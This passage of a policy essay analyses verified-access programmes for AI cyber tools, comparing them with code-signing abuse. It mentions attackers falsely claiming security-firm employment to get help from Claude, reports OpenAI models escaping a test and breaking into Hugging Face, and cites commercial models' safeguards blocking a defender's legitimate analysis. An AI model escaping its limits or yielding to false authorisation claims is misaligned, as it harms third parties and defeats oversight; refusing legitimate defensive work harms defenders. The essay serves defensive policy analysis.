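If no case becomes public by the end of 2027, that will be only moderate evidence against the prediction, because a company may not notice a theft or may keep it quiet. A published audit that looked for takeovers across thousands of verified accounts and found none would be much stronger evidence against it.

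### False identities

The market for signing certificates has already undergone the change predicted here. Earlier research had found that most certificates used to sign malware were stolen. Kozák and colleagues concluded that by 2017, certificates issued specially for abuse had become the most common kind. About 45% of the abused certificates whose timing they could measure had signed malware within a month of issue, which is hard to explain by theft alone.

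Their explanation is that stolen keys are an unreliable supply. A thief pays no fee for a key but can't count on finding another one next month, while someone who has learned to pass a CA's identity check can do it again whenever a customer wants a certificate. If short-lived keys make theft from AI accounts less rewarding, a dependable supply of false identities should become more attractive, as it was for Fox Tempest.

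The confidence is only 60% because there are two good reasons AI might be different. An impostor with an AI account has to send every request to the company that admitted them, whereas one with a certificate can sign malware without the CA seeing it. Stolen AI sessions are so plentiful that using them may remain easier than gaining admission as an impostor, even if each session lasts only a few days.

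The most important safeguard is a check for people who reapply after being banned or refused. A company can compare each new applicant with the accounts it has closed, using documents, payment details, devices and patterns of use as well as names. It can also contact the firm named in the application, using contact details that the applicant did not supply. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to an honest firm that left out a document but gives an impostor another attempt, so reviewers should see the old application next to the new one.

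Anyone testing the prediction would need AI companies to publish how many verified accounts they closed and why. The prediction would be wrong if, a year or two after hardware login became compulsory, more accounts were still being closed because they were stolen than because they were opened under false identities.

### Misuse by genuine members

Vulnerable drivers and remote-support programs passed every identity check because they came from the named publisher. A verified tester who attacks a stranger's network would also pass, because the tester is who they claim to be.

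But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because most people who abused those tools were outsiders who could get a copy anywhere, and the publisher didn't know who they were. An approved AI user has given a name and often an employer, and can lose a career or go to prison for misuse. That should deter most people, though probably not everyone in a large programme.

The model itself may sometimes go beyond what the member intended. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI used a simulation of the incident to train GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a customer sets. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when someone asks for high-risk work. These measures should prevent some accidents, but a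 dishonest member can set false limits, for instance by describing a stranger's network as a client's.

Narrow scope reduces the number of people who could misuse the access. Anthropic advises members to keep each tier in its own workspace and give access only to staff who need it. But on its Team plan the access applies to every user, so if three people in a 40-person company do security work, the other 37 get it too.

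Monitoring can catch some of the remaining misuse, but it requires honest members to let the provider see sessions that may contain unfixed flaws. In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing it. After complaints, the company's safety lead, Fouad Matin, said that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent misuse. A misunderstanding like this can do lasting damage if it leads members to seek exemptions from data retention, because the company can then review less of their activity.

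The prediction would look too pessimistic if companies asked a random sample of members for the written permission for their tests and nearly all could produce it. Such an audit would also be a useful safeguard.

### Unverified claims

Web crawlers' names were easy to copy because the sender wrote them. Ordinary AI models have a similar weakness. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that safety systems mostly infer who is asking, and why, from what the user has typed, and an attacker can make that up. For example, attackers falsely told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm.

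Attackers should find it much harder to get into a verified tier this way, because the AI company records each member's status in its own systems, where users can't edit it. This route therefore carries over less than the others. The weak points are likely to be products that pass on a claim without checking it. For example, a platform might tell the model that all its users are approved testers when it has verified only some of them. Proofpoint's customers had a similar problem when their relays accepted mail from anybody's Microsoft 365 account.

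The remedy is to verify any claim that would change what the model will do, and to give unverified claims no weight. For a penetration test, the system's owner could confirm permission directly from an address on its own domain.

This is the easiest of the four predictions to test. Researchers could send an ordinary model the same risky requests with and without a false claim of authorisation. The prediction would be wrong if the model helped equally often in both cases, because the false claim would no longer help. It would also be wrong if typing such a claim regularly gave people access to a verified tier.

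### What shorter thefts would change

Suppose an AI company has 10,000 verified accounts. Thieves take over 50 of them and abuse each for 66 days. Other people open 20 under false identities, and each of those lasts 39 days. The company then starts cutting off stolen access after seven days.

| | Accounts | Days each, before | Account-days, before | Days each, after | Account-days, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
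| Stolen | 50 | 66 | 3,300 | 7 | 350 |
| False identity | 20 | 39 | 780 | 39 | 780 |
| Total | 70 | | 4,080 | | 1,130 |

The numbers of accounts are invented. The 66 days is the average time it took to detect malware signed with stolen keys, and the 39 days is the average for malware signed under fake identities. Detection could be much faster or slower for AI.

On these assumptions, abuse falls by 72%, and the share from false identities rises from 19% to 69%. This changes which safeguard the company should work on next. Shortening stolen access further, from seven days to one, would save another 300 account-days, while keeping out half the false identities would save 390. If all 20 impostors came back once under new names and each lasted another 39 days, they would add 780 account-days and bring the total to 1,910.

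The seven-day limit is also optimistic. If a key expires within a week, a thief who copied it once loses access, but a thief whose malware is still on the victim's computer can copy the replacement.

The example leaves out genuine members who misuse their access. If ten of them did so undetected for a year, they would add 3,650 account-days, more than three times what remains after the change. Account-days also don't measure harm, so a single day spent attacking a hospital could matter more than a month of minor fraud.

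### The case for verified access

Supporters of verified access point out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that AI developers copy the "know your customer" checks banks use against money laundering. It also proposes that users submit a statement of intended use for review, and that developers restrict fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) because it can add dangerous abilities. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) apply the same idea to biological AI tools, with three tiers of checks. They argue that filters work poorly for biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do.

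Wybitul makes the most careful version of the argument. If a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing, since they can still accept the refusal, and they gain the option to verify. He adds that safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers.

The first half of this is convincing, but the history of code signing casts doubt on the second. An impostor may get through when a company makes exceptions, but not when it refuses everyone. Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check costs less than $2 per user, and expects it mainly to leave a trail for investigators and discourage some attackers. He would require professional certifications for the riskiest material.

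He also considers requiring verification for questions that models now answer freely, which would hinder attackers who split a harmful question into innocent-looking parts. He estimates that even requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The burden would fall almost entirely on people who work or study in the field.

Other supporters are more concerned with timing. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) defines "differential access" as shaping who can use advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage. It recommends promoting wide use of low-risk abilities, managing access to riskier ones, and limiting the most dangerous to a select few. It warns that refusing access to all defenders would leave them exposed to attackers who get similar tools elsewhere. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft,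 called for a surge in AI-powered defence during what they described as a narrow "defenders' window" (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*).

The Hugging Face break-in gave supporters an example. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) writes that the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team switched to a Chinese open-weight model and analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Ondrejka, whose company sells AI software to the military and would benefit from looser access rules, concedes that intruders will steal credentials and that insiders are also a danger.

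Verified access would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had already been approved. Even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier is slow for a company in the middle of an attack, so defenders need to apply before an emergency.

Supporters disagree about the government's role. The America First Policy Institute welcomes a June 2026 US order that set up a voluntary framework for early access by trusted defenders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* opposes strict licensing but doubts that the voluntary framework is enough for federal agencies and critical infrastructure.

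### Doubts about the gate and who runs it

InfoStealers predicts that identity checks on AI users will fail, as it says they have at cryptocurrency exchanges, because criminals already have ways round them. The history of code signing partly supports this, since determined criminals can usually get through. But a check can still be useful if it makes access expensive, unreliable or short-lived, and signing malware became more expensive when Microsoft tightened its rules. InfoStealers is more convincing when it warns that AI companies will collect passports and other documents that thieves could use for further fraud. Wybitul also accepts that linking people's real names to their questions creates a risk of surveillance.

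Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that being admitted by an AI company doesn't show that a customer is ready to use the model safely. This matters most for customers who get a powerful tool before deciding who may use it and on which systems.

RUSI accepts that tiers have reasonable arguments behind them, but objects on grounds of accountability. It asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what an applicant can do after a wrong decision. Anthropic publishes many of its conditions and allows new applications, but it decides for itself whether the conditions are met, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Some discretion is necessary, because an impostor would learn a lot from a full explanation of every refusal. An independent reviewer could see the reasons without giving them to the applicant.

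### Small and foreign defenders

Access rules can exclude the organisations that most need help. In one example in *Asymmetry by Design*, a developer with a potentially high-risk system gives managed access to security providers, software suppliers and critical infrastructure, but restricts access for small businesses and the general public. This makes sense for security because a small firm is less able to protect the access and its systems matter less to everyone else. But small firms also face attackers, who don't have to pass an access review.

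Suppose 1,000 small firms apply and five are fronts for criminals. A stricter rule stops four of the five but rejects 300 of the 995 honest firms, or 75 honest firms for each front it stops. Whether the rule is justified depends on how much damage a front could do with the access and how easily it could get the same help from an open model.

In June 2026, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* warned that most governments, central banks and organisations could come to depend on US firms for their security. Access has widened since then, particularly in October, when Anthropic added Mythos models to its Cyber Verification Program. But the June suspension showed that foreign users could suddenly lose access to a model. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing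 the AI Credibility War to Itself* argues that the US also risks wasting the time it gains from its restrictions if it doesn't bring allies along.

Requiring a professional certificate can exclude applicants from countries where it is unavailable, so Wybitul suggests that AI companies work with regional authorities and review such cases by hand. This is slower than an automatic check and gives impostors another process to exploit, but without it companies would turn away capable researchers because of where they live.

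Approval alone may not be enough for a small defender. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Ee and Kraprayoon add that many hospitals, utilities and port authorities lack the staff to use such a model. They want governments to pay for tools built for these organisations and for engineers to install them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly supports combining trusted access with quick decisions about which flaws matter most and an effective way to fix them.

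*Asymmetry by Design* suggests another way to reach such organisations. A government or AI company would keep control of a powerful model and use it to test the organisations' systems for them. A hospital would then only have to prove that the systems are its own. It would still need somebody to fix any flaws the test found, and hospitals often can't switch off their equipment to install an update.
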